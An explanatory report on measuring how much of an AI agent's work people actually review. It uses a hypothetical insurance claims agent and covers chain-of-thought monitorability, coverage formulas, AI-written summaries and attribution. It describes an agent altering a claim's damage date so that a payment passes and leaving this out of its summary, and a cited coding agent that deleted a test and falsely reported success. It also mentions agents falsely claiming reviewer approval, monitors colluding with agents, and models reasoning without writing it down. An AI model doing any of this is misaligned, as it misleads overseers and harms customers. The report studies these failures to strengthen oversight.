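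## Steps in an agent's work that no person sees

The employee could explain few of the agent's decisions because she never saw most of the steps behind them. Whether the insurer can count a claim as inspected depends on what happened to the steps she didn't see, and on how it combines steps into a whole task.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose one of the 96 claims where she read only the letter is for a burst pipe. The agent opens the policy, reads the customer's email, asks a second agent to value the damage, checks for fraud, updates the claims record, pays the customer €3,200 and sends the letter. A person can see some of these steps much more easily than others.

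| Class of step | Example from the claim | What the employee would need to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the user | The letter offering €3,200 | Nothing more, since it is in her queue |
| Logged but unread | The agent edits the date of the damage in the claims record | The log, and about an hour to read it |
| Summarised or hidden by the product | The agent's reasons for ruling out fraud, which appear on screen as "Fraud check complete" | The original text, if the AI company releases it |
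| Passed only between agents | The second agent's warning that it guessed the size of the kitchen | The second agent's log, and a link from it to this claim |
| Never logged | A search of the customer's old claims, using a tool that nobody connected to the log | Another system's records, if they exist |

The class of a step depends partly on who is looking. An engineer at the AI company may be able to read reasoning that the insurer cannot. The class can also change over time. If the insurer deletes its logs after a month, steps that no one has read by then become unreadable.

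Products differ in how much of a model's written reasoning they show. *Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment of methods for governing AI systems in use, reports that OpenAI deliberately provides only summaries for several of its reasoning models, for safety reasons. Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. Google displays the full reasoning in its own console, but software that calls the model directly receives only a cryptographic signature instead. An insurer that built its agent on that interface would not have the reasoning even if it kept every log.

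Messages between agents are easy to lose. If the second agent reports "€3,200, but I guessed the floor area" and the first records only the amount, an employee who reads the claim's complete log will see 25 of 25 actions but won't learn about the guess. The unlogged search doesn't lower her coverage either, because it isn't counted in the denominator.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A language model often writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts. But it can also do some of the work in its internal calculations, without writing anything down.

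The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how much of an agent's work people can still observe. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In practice the observer is often another AI model that reads the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing new models for AISI before release. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in May.

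In one of the tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. The researchers measured difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best of the earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A log of such a solution would show only the question and the answer. The test shows what a model can do without writing, and a claims agent may still write out most of its reasoning, but a settlement calculation that would take a person half an hour could now appear in a log as a single figure.

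AI companies also report that models are becoming harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that monitorability fell substantially with GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI team including Pachocki found that models better at predicting text can also do more without written reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. The team expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve, although it calls its measures imperfect proxies.

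An agent's written reasoning, even when complete, may not match the calculation that produced its answer, and *Beyond Training* finds that current evidence does not establish that they match. So an employee who reads the agent's entire log may still not have inspected everything that determined the settlement. Payments and changes to records are a firmer basis for review because other systems record them too.

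### A sound letter after an improper step

Suppose the pipe burst on 28 February and the customer's policy began on 1 March. The agent changes the date of the damage to 3 March, finds that the policy now covers it, and pays. The letter has the right name, a plausible amount and an apology for the delay. If the employee compared the letter with the claims record, the two would match, because the agent altered the record first. She would discover the change only from the claim's log, the customer's original email or the database's edit history.

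In that case the letter looks sound but the payment is wrong. A flawed process can also produce a correct result. If one claim in 50 is fraudulent, an agent that never checks for fraud will still settle 98% of claims correctly, provided it makes no other mistakes. An employee who reads the letter to an honest customer cannot tell that the agent skipped the check. Skipping it did no harm in that claim, but it matters because the agent will probably do the same next time.

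A skipped check is particularly hard to count because it isn't among the steps the agent took. If the insurer's procedure requires 25 actions and the agent takes 24, a person who reads all 24 has seen 100% of what it did. She will notice the missing action only if she knows it was required. For required checks, the insurer should count the steps on its own list, including any the agent left out.

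### Three rules for combining steps

A roll-up rule sets when a larger unit, such as a task, counts as inspected, based on which of its parts a person has seen. The "any" rule counts a task if a person saw at least one step, and the "all" rule counts it only if a person saw every step. Under the "in proportion" rule, a task with 5 of its 50 steps seen counts as one tenth of a task.

Suppose each task has n steps, and people see each step with probability q, independently of the others. The expected coverage of tasks is

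Any = 1 − (1 − q)^n

All = q^n

In proportion = q

If tasks have 50 steps and each step has an independent chance q = 0.1 of being read, the chance that nobody sees any step of a task is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the "any" rule gives coverage of 99.5%. For the same reading, the "all" rule gives 0.1^50, which is practically zero, and the "in proportion" rule gives 10%.

The "any" rule also gives higher figures for longer tasks. With q still at 0.1, it counts 41% of 5-step tasks as inspected and 93% of 25-step tasks. If an agent begins to take more steps per task, the figure climbs towards 100% even though people still see one step in ten. The "all" rule gives lower figures as tasks get longer, and people would have to see 98.6% of steps for half of all 50-step tasks to count.

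In practice, reading is rarely so scattered, since someone who opens a log tends to read a good part of it. If the employee read one log in ten from beginning to end and nothing else, coverage would be 10% under every rule. A wide gap between "any" and "all" is a sign that people are seeing small pieces of many tasks. The insurer has such a gap, with 50% of claims covered under "any", 2% under "all" and 3.9% in proportion, if sending the letter is one of the 25 actions and reading it counts as seeing that action.

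The "any" rule is most useful for finding work that no person has looked at. Half of the insurer's claims had no human attention, which its regulator would probably want to know. Proportional coverage helps in planning reviewers' hours, but it gives a postcode lookup the same weight as a payment.

### Consequential steps, and who chooses them

Few managers would want someone to watch every routine step, such as a postcode lookup. A fourth rule could therefore count a task as inspected if a person saw all its consequential steps, no matter how many others they skipped.

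Suppose 4 of a task's 50 steps are consequential. If people still see each step at random with probability 0.1, only 0.1^4, or 0.01%, of tasks count as inspected. If they look only at the 4 consequential steps and see each with probability 0.95, about 81% of tasks count, although they have seen fewer than 8% of all steps. Of the four rules, only this one gives reviewers credit for choosing the consequential steps.

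But the figure now depends on which decisions are listed as consequential. If all 4 decisions in an insurance claim are listed, the insurer's coverage is 2%, because the employee saw all of them only in the 4 complete logs. If only the final decision is listed, coverage is 50%, so a manager could raise the figure by shortening the list.

In their discussion of AI research, Pistillo and colleagues single out approvals that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong, such as approval to start a costly training run, release a model or weaken the oversight of other agents. They report that people at AI companies still make the most consequential of these decisions. As a starting point, the same test would put payments and refusals on the insurer's list, but somebody would have to judge what counts as severe.

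An AI model could do the sorting. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude score the risk of tool calls from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, deploying bug fixes to live web applications 3.6, and routine checks on a system's health 1.1. Anthropic intended the scores for comparing actions, so they have no natural threshold above which an action counts as consequential.

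The scores also came from single tool calls, not whole runs. Changing a date in a database is easy to undo and a €3,200 payment on an accepted claim is routine, so neither would stand out by itself, but together they show that the agent paid for damage outside the policy period. This is one reason to be cautious about the study's finding that just 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Another is that the figure is an average across very different agents. The insurer's agent sends 200 letters in 5,000 actions. If sending a customer a letter is as final as sending an email, which was Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, then at least 4% of this agent's actions are irreversible.

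The agent could ask for a person when it reaches an important step. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, paused for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Requests for approval or confirmation before acting made up about 11% of its common reasons for stopping. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who seems to agree, comparing agents to children who want a juice box opened as urgently as they want help with a bleeding finger.

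An agent's requests can add steps to the list, but they shouldn't remove any. The insurer would do better to write the list before the week begins, by type of action, so that it includes every payment, refusal and edit to a customer's record, however minor it looks. Someone who doesn't have to report the coverage figure should write the list. The employee could then read a random sample of the remaining steps to look for any that should have been on the list.

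### How much agents do between human contacts

Most stretches of unsupervised work are short, at least in the data Anthropic published in February. A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Duration is only a rough guide to the number of unseen steps, since a faster model does more in the same time and several subagents can work at once.

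People seem to be less involved in more complicated work. Among tool calls by Anthropic's customers, 87% on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, for the reason given earlier. Anthropic's own staff stepped in 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Experienced users use automatic approval more, perhaps partly because they have changed a default setting that requires approval for each action.

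By August 2026, agents were doing far more work at Anthropic than its employees could watch. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In research, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The count includes only sessions that employees ran interactively, adds up the time of subagents, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes a 40-hour week for each employee.

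A broader count could give a much higher ratio. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August. If they ran all week, that would be about 5 million hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, puts the company's staff at more than 3,500, who would work about 140,000 hours in a 40-hour week. That would be about 36 agent hours for each staff hour, though some agents may have spent part of the week waiting.

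Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their interactive agents wrote in a week. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department, and the last column below is calculated from those results.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Most a person could read in a 40-hour week |
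|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 100% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 100% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

An engineer would need 424 hours to read about 8.5 million tokens. If she read for two hours every working day, she would cover 2.4% of them in a five-day week. Her agents would also have to wait while she read. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents already spend about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. A company that wants faster output therefore has a reason to ask for less review.

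OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the extreme case. At the same reading speed, one person would need 6.5 million hours to read its 130 billion tokens, or about 3,100 years of 40-hour weeks without holidays. Pistillo and colleagues' higher estimate is consistent with somewhat slower reading or shorter working years. OpenAI would have needed about 74,000 people reading without a break to keep up with the agents during the 88 hours they ran.

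### Whether it is enough to review results

Since nobody can read all of this, reviewers may be tempted to check only the final output. Managers mostly treat human staff this way. A head of claims doesn't track which files a handler opens or in what order. If the settlements are fair and the customers don't complain, she assumes the handler is doing the job properly.

Some evidence suggests that this can work for agents. The employment study compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the code base. The Korean summary reports no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted the two kinds of code. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and it has not released the underlying data, but the comparison is sensible. The computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof is an even better example.

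Both examples depend on results that are unusually easy to check, because people can run code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that in fields such as law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's output may take significant effort. If the insurer's agent offers €40,000 for a back injury that deserves €55,000, the letter will look just as reasonable as a correct one. To catch the error, the employee would have to see how the agent arrived at the amount, or value the injury herself.

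A good result doesn't show what else happened along the way. If 10,000 agents produce a correct proof, for example, the proof is no evidence about their other actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that one recent incident occurred during AISI's own testing. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues more broadly that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that systems should not become more capable at the expense of scrutiny.

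Employers do inspect how people do their work when a mistake would be serious, which weakens the comparison with human staff. Many require a second signature on large payments, and hospitals keep records of who opened a patient's file. Employers can also question an employee about a decision months later, and her colleagues may notice if she always skips the fraud check.

If a result is easy to reverse, finding the error afterwards may be enough. But a customer who receives €3,200 by mistake may have spent it before anybody reads the letter, and one who is wrongly refused money for repairs may have lived with a flooded kitchen for weeks. A person has to check steps like these before the agent acts.

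Reviewing only the result seems sufficient when a mistake would be visible in it, someone would see the mistake in time to undo it, and the agent could do no separate harm on the way. This may be enough for a cracked windscreen claim if the agent can only read the policy and the garage's invoice and propose a payment. It is not enough for the burst-pipe claim, because the agent could edit the record a reviewer would use to check its work. The insurer could review every edit, or it could remove the agent's permission to change the date of the damage so that the employee has one fewer step to inspect on every claim.

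## Whether reading an AI-written summary counts as review

An AI model could summarize each claim's log for the insurer's employee, cutting it from 15,000 words to 600 and her reading time from about an hour to about two and a half minutes. In the time she now spends reading 4 complete logs, she could read 100 summaries. Coverage would be 50% if reading the summary counts as inspecting the claim, and zero if she has to read the log itself.

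### Who writes the summary

In the burst-pipe claim, the agent changed the date of the damage to 3 March, which brought the damage within the policy period. If the same agent writes the summary, the employee might read that a pipe burst on 3 March, that the policy was in force and that the fraud check found nothing. The agent takes the date from the record it altered, so the summary agrees with both the record and the letter. Whatever led the agent to change the date may also lead it to omit the change from the summary.

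A different model is more likely to report the change, because it reads the edit in the log and hasn't already treated 3 March as correct. But it might mistake the edit for a routine correction and omit it. It also can't report anything missing from the log, such as the second agent's guess about the size of the kitchen.

Either the agent or a different model could link each statement to its source. "3 March" might link to the claims record or, better, to the customer's email with the real date. Links make it quick to check what is in a summary, but a fact the summary leaves out has no link.

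### The case for counting it

The argument for counting summaries goes like this:

1. Officials and managers have long made decisions using digests that their subordinates prepare.
2. The law accepts that they have properly considered the matter.
3. A digest lets one person cover far more work than the original documents would.
4. So a person who has read an AI-written digest of some work has reviewed that work.

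The first premise is plainly true. The second is true under conditions that courts have set out in cases about officials who hadn't read the evidence.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agencies in Kansas City challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that capped their charges. The law entitled them to a "full hearing". An examiner had taken the testimony and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument, but the agencies alleged that the Secretary himself had neither heard nor read any of it and knew only what his employees had told him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the order would be invalid if this were true, and sent the case back so that the agencies could try to prove it.

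The Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear." It allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence, provided the Secretary himself considered and appraised the evidence that justified his findings. The Court applied this rule to decisions that resemble a judge's, as distinct from ordinary executive action. It also refused to accept the words "careful consideration of the entire record" in the order as proof, because officials could then meet the legal requirement just by saying they had. A box marked "reviewed" in the insurer's software deserves similar caution.

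When the case returned, the U.S. Supreme Court (1938) voided the order because the agencies had not had a full hearing. According to PastPaperHero's study guide *Morgan v. United States*, the officials who presented the government's case had also prepared extensive material. This roughly parallels an agent summarising its own work.

In the Australian case *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a land commissioner had recommended granting land to Aboriginal people without knowing that it contained a mining company's uranium deposit. The company told the government where the deposit was, but the department's summary for a later minister omitted this. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister can't be expected to read all the papers and that a summary may leave out trivial facts. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister must consider, the minister has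 not considered that fact. By this reasoning, an employee who carefully reads a summary that omits the changed date still has not reviewed the change.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) concerned a minister's 25-year ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island, in South Australia, which he imposed to protect Aboriginal heritage. The law required him to consider a report on the site and the public's representations attached to it. About 400 representations reached his office in Canberra the day before he decided, while he was in or near Sydney. An adviser read them and told him the report adequately reflected them.

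The court held that this was not enough. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a document involves "an active intellectual process" directed at that document. Staff could sort the representations, group identical ones and summarise technical material. But some representations relied on photographs to make their point, and the minister needed to see those himself. Insurance claims often rely on photographs too. The adviser's assurance also resembles an AI model's report that "the letter is consistent with the log", which gives the employee a conclusion but little she could use to judge it.

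The most recent of these rulings, the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), is more favourable to summaries. A minister had refused to restore Joseph McQueen's visa. McQueen's representations and the other material came to 213 pages, including letters from his partner and children. The minister read none of this material, only a 13-page departmental submission and a 15-page draft of the reasons for his decision. Two lower courts held that the minister had to consider McQueen's representations directly.

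The High Court disagreed. It held that a minister may rely on a summary alone if the summary is accurate and "contains a full account of the essential content". McQueen had not identified any error or missing argument. The summary omitted further detail, the handwriting and some of the tone, but the Court considered none of these essential.

The reasons the minister signed also included a statement that he had considered McQueen's documents. The Court did not accept this as accurate but still upheld the decision. A decision based on a summary can therefore be lawful even if a claim to have reviewed the underlying documents is false.

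In all these rulings, someone had dealt with the original material. An examiner had taken the testimony in Kansas City, the adviser had read the representations about the bridge, and officials had presumably read McQueen's 213 pages. The High Court of Australia explained that the law treats a department's collective knowledge as the minister's own. If an AI model writes the summary of an insurance claim, it may be that no one at the insurer knows what is in the log, so there is no human knowledge to attribute to the employee. The cases therefore offer much less support for relying on a summary when nobody has read the original than when somebody else has.

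One advantage of an AI summary over a conversation with an adviser is that it leaves a text to compare with the original. In the bridge case, the adviser gave evidence for about three days, and the trial judge still found the account of her discussions with the minister "vague and nebulous".

The third premise is the strongest. In the same four hours, the employee can cover 25 times as many claims by reading summaries. Even if she caught only half as many problems per claim, she would find 12.5 times as many in total. Summaries can also reveal patterns that can't be seen in any one log. Anthropic has described a method in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, partly to find uses that are harmful only in aggregate, such as click farms. The insurer could use the same method to check whether its agent makes lower offers to customers in one town.

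This is a good reason to give reviewers summaries, but the conclusion follows only if the summary contains the problems a reviewer would have found in the log.

### The case against counting it

If nobody has compared the summary with the log, an employee who uses it to approve the AI's work is relying on more AI output that nobody has reviewed.

Instead of checking every summary, the insurer could test the model that writes them. As with the 60 letters, finding no faults in 60 randomly chosen summaries would put the upper limit on the share of faulty summaries at about 5%. But the employee would need more than 60 hours to read the logs and compare the summaries with them, and would have to repeat the test whenever the insurer changed the model or its instructions.

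Omissions are a more serious problem, because a summary may look complete to someone who hasn't read the original. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, gives an example from a study by the AI research organisation Transluce. A coding agent assigned to update a set of software tests failed to convert one, deleted it and then reported "Integration Tests Converted ✅". The agent had mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning just before the report, so a reviewer could have learned of it from the transcript but not from the report alone.

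Transluce examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's use of agents. An AI judge looked for sessions in which the agent oversold its success by making overconfident, misleading or false statements. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) and in 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions (about 4).

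At the higher rate, the insurer would have three or four such claims a week, and at the lower rate about one every five weeks. The large gap between the two sources suggests that neither rate would transfer reliably to another company. Both are also imperfect measures of how often summaries are false. They leave out milder overselling, which would make the true rate higher, but they include misleading statements made at any point in a session rather than only in the summary, which would make it lower. The researchers refined the judge's instructions to avoid false positives among severe cases.

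In some of the study's severe cases, agents falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work. A summary can therefore be wrong about the review as well as the work. If the insurer counted claims whose summary included "second check completed", its coverage figure could include checks that never happened.

Pull request descriptions have the same weakness when an agent writes them. A developer who read "all tests converted" and approved the change without opening the code would have approved the deletion too. Code-hosting sites show removed lines beside the description, so the developer can easily compare the two, but the insurer's employee has no such display of what the agent changed in a claims record.

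The insurer could build one with ordinary software that counts the payments, refusals and edits in a log and puts the totals at the top of the summary. In the burst-pipe claim, the employee would see "1 edit to the claims record" above text that mentioned no edit, and she would know to open the log. This works only for events that the insurer lists in advance and that reach the log, so it wouldn't reveal the guess about the kitchen.

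A summary may also repeat a mistake in the work, such as a misread flood exclusion, just as an agent may when it checks its own work. Using a different model to write the summary reduces this risk, but that model may have been built in much the same way. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or even collude with them. The best remedy is to link the summary to the policy wording, so that the employee can read the flood clause herself.

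Summaries could also influence readers by what they emphasise. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it is still a reason to keep the agent's recommendation out of a summary until the reviewer has formed her own view.

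### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK government has tested AI summaries in asylum decisions, where an omission could be very serious. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week pilots in 2024, 60 and then 45 decision-makers used the tool, and each pilot had a comparison group of 15. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

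Decision-makers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Decisions made with and without summaries did about equally well in quality checks, and none of the reasons given for a failed check related to the tool.

Technical specialists had checked every summary before the decision-makers saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, so the finding on quality applies only to summaries that had already passed a human check. At a 9% rate, 18 of the insurer's 200 weekly summaries would be faulty. The Home Office doesn't report how many of the removed summaries contained false statements and how many had omissions, which matters because a reader can check only what a summary includes.

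The decision-makers were also not supposed to rely on the summary alone. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, describes the tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim. The trial is therefore good evidence that a summary can help people read a transcript faster, but it did not test whether a summary could replace the transcript.

The pilot's summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result. In the survey after the first pilot, which only 26 people answered, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users, probably six people, were not fully confident in the summaries.

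Three barristers have raised the same concerns about omissions. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports on their opinion, which the campaign organisation Open Rights Group commissioned. The barristers point out that the tool writes new text instead of indexing the transcript, and may "filter out" crucial information. They see "a significant risk" that decision-makers who rely on summaries without reviewing the evidence in full will overlook something relevant.

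The barristers also object that asylum seekers can't see the summaries, although they are well placed to correct them. Showing people the summary of their own case is a sensible safeguard, but it works better when they would benefit from correcting it. A customer whose claim the insurer had refused would gladly point out a missing fact, but the customer with the burst pipe might not mention that it had burst before the policy began.

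### Summaries that decide what people see

A summary can affect review even if the reviewer later reads the original. At Anthropic, AI models filter and summarise flagged transcripts before people review about 50 a week. The company's August 2026 risk report, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, lists summarisation among the steps that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate.

If the reviewers read all 50 transcripts in full, it is accurate to count them as read. But if a summary leaves out a problem, that transcript might not be chosen as one of the 50. The coverage figure would be the same whether the 50 transcripts chosen from the summaries were the worst of the week or harmless.

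Repeated summarising makes omissions more likely. If, hypothetically, a summary includes 80% of the problems in its source, and a summary of that summary includes 80% of those, 64% of the original problems reach the reader. A reader who notices 70% of these would catch about 45% of the original problems. The second summary might omit fewer problems than the first, however, because the first had already made them prominent.

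### How to record and discount summary-only review

The insurer can avoid most of the dispute by recording claims that a person reviewed only through an AI-written summary as a separate class. It can then discount them according to how well this kind of review performs in tests:

Share of problems caught = share that the summary includes × share of those that the reader notices

If a summary omits 20% of problems and readers catch 70% of those it includes, they catch

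(1 − 0.20) × 0.70 = 0.56, or 56%

This assumes the reader misses every problem the summary omits. If something in the summary made her suspicious enough to open the log, and she found a tenth of the omitted problems there, the total would rise to 58%.

People also miss problems when they read complete logs, so the insurer should measure how often that happens. Suppose the employee catches 80% of the problems in logs she reads in full. A review by summary is then worth 0.56 ÷ 0.80, or 70%, of a full review. If she spends about eight hours on review in a later week, she could read 4 complete logs and the summaries of 96 other claims.

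| What the employee read | Claims | Share of claims | Chance of catching a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 4 | 2% | 80% |
| AI-written summary only | 96 | 48% | 56% |
| Neither | 100 | 50% | 0% |

If problems are equally likely in every claim, she would catch 28% of the week's problems, compared with 1.6% from the 4 logs alone. The insurer could describe her work as equivalent to about 71 full reviews, or 36% of claims, but it should also publish the rows of the table. If it reported only "50% reviewed", readers wouldn't know that she reviewed nearly all of those claims through summaries. Reporting "2% reviewed" would leave out the summaries, where she found most of the problems.

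To estimate the rates, the insurer could plant known problems in copies of old logs, such as a changed date or a skipped fraud check. The model would summarise the logs, and the insurer would record which problems appeared in the summaries, then mix those summaries into the employee's ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues note that clinical laboratories must similarly process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They add that such tests probably overstate detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

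A small test gives only a rough estimate of the discount. If the summaries omit 4 of 20 planted problems, the 95% confidence interval for the omission rate is about 6% to 44%. Even if the 70% for readers were exact, the share caught could be from 39% to 66%. With 20 omissions among 100 planted problems, that range narrows to 50% to 61%.

An average can also hide a type of problem that never appears in the summaries. Suppose changed dates make up 20% of all problems, and the model omits every one of them but nothing else. The average is still 56%, but the employee could read all 200 summaries without finding any changed dates. The insurer should measure omissions separately for each serious type of problem, and have a person check the original records for any type the summaries omit.

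### When a summary could count in full

Reading a summary could count as much as reading the log if people who read summaries caught at least as many problems of every serious type. This is possible because reading a 15,000-word log for an hour is tiring, and tired readers may miss problems. If a summary omitted only 2% of problems and readers noticed 82% of the rest, they would catch about 80%, the same as the employee catches in complete logs. The tests would need enough planted problems to rule out a large difference, and the results would apply only to the model, instructions and kind of claim the insurer tested.

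The insurer should also use a different model from the one that settled the claim, link the statements to original documents rather than records the agent can edit, and let the employee open the log at any time. Where the law requires a person to consider the original, as it did for some of the representations about the bridge, no test result would make a summary enough.

The insurer should record that the employee read a summary, even when it gives the summary full weight. If it later discovers that the model was leaving out changed dates, it will know which claims to reopen.

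## Attributing work made by people and AI together

All 200 of the insurer's claims were clearly AI work, because the agent settled them and the employee only looked at some of the results. Much office work is harder to classify. Suppose a manager writes an outline, an AI model drafts a report from it, and the manager rewrites part of the draft. Whether the report belongs in the denominator of a coverage figure depends on the attribution rule, a rule for whether, or how far, mixed work counts as AI-produced. The same rule has to apply to the numerator, since a colleague who reads the report has reviewed AI work only if the report counts as AI work.

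### Four attribution rules

Suppose the manager wants a 1,000-word report on whether to raise premiums for houses near a river. The model drafts all of it from her outline, and she rewrites 300 words.

A rule based on origin attributes each word or line to whoever produced it. The model produced 700 of the final 1,000 words, so the report counts as 70% AI work. This is easy to calculate, but it gives a word of background about the river the same weight as a word of the recommendation.

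A rule based on contribution attributes the work to whoever did the difficult part. If the manager's outline already contained the flood data, the argument and the new premium, the report is human work. It is AI work if the outline was just five headings and the model found the data and calculated the premium. This rule is probably closest to what people mean when they ask who made something, but somebody has to judge which part was difficult.

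Under a threshold rule, a piece is AI work if the AI-made share exceeds a set level. The report counts as AI work at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%. Near the threshold, a small edit can change the result. At 80%, the report would count if the manager had rewritten 199 words, but not if she had rewritten 201.

Under a contact rule, any use of AI makes the whole piece AI work. All 1,000 words would count even if the model had only corrected the manager's spelling. Nobody has to measure how much the person and the AI each contributed, but in an office whose word processor has AI built in, nearly everything counts as AI work.

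One formula covers all four rules if the pieces are the same length. Let a be the share of a piece that counts as AI work, and let r be 1 if somebody reviewed the piece and 0 if nobody did. Then

Coverage = sum of (a × r) ÷ sum of a

For the river report, a is 0.7 under the origin rule and either 0 or 1 under the others.

Suppose the manager's department produces 100 reports of this length in a quarter. An agent writes 10 routine reports by itself. Managers and a model produce 30 mixed reports in the same way as the river report. Managers write the other 60, and a model changes about 50 words in each. Colleagues who take no part in the writing read 1 of the agent's reports, 12 of the mixed ones and 48 of the lightly edited ones. The model does the difficult part in 10 of the mixed reports, and colleagues read 3 of those 10.

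| Rule | River report | AI work in the department | Reviewed by a colleague | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 70% AI work | 34,000 words | 11,800 words | 35% |
| Contribution | Depends on the outline | 20 reports | 4 reports | 20% |
| Threshold of 50% | AI work | 40 reports | 13 reports | 33% |
| Threshold of 80% | Human work | 10 reports | 1 report | 10% |
| Contact | AI work | 100 reports | 61 reports | 61% |

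The contact rule gives the highest coverage here, although it seems the strictest, because it brings in 60 reports that managers wrote and colleagues usually read. The department would do better to publish coverage separately for each group of reports: 10% for those the agent wrote, 40% for the mixed ones and 80% for the lightly edited ones. This would show that the reports with the least human work also get the least human review.

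### What the records show

Programmers have the best records of AI use, though these records rarely show how much the AI did. When a programmer commits a change, she can end the commit message with standard lines called trailers. A "Co-authored-by" trailer names someone else who worked on the change. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, add one naming the AI unless the user turns this off.

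A trailer applies to a whole commit, so it suits the contact rule best. If a developer combines nine of her own commits with one that has an AI trailer, the resulting large commit may list the AI as a co-author. If she instead pastes the agent's code into a new commit, that commit may have no trailer.

Under *AI Coding Assistants*, a policy in the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), contributions made with AI tools should carry the line "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model). AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify that a contribution meets the project's terms. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated and takes full responsibility for the code.

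The tag originally named the AI tool and the model version. In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed dropping both, arguing that they gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026) circulated the change for comment in *Coding-assistants: simplify attribution* and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting code. Another proposal, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), would have deleted the requirement entirely. It's FOSS (2026) reports in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* that the policy also began without a promise of enforcement. A count of tagged commits therefore likely understates AI use, even before allowing for people who conceal it.

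In reply to Corbet, the developer Konstantin Ryabitsev described a more detailed tag he had been trying out, which lists what the model did, such as "design, codegen, tests". The list would help someone apply the contribution rule, since a model that designed a change has usually done more of the difficult work than one that only wrote tests for it. He did not ask for the tag to be added to the policy.

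The origin rule needs more detailed records, such as an editor log of which text a model inserted and which a person typed. This works well if the manager does everything in one program, but if she copies the draft from a chat window into her word processor, the log may show only that she pasted 1,000 words.

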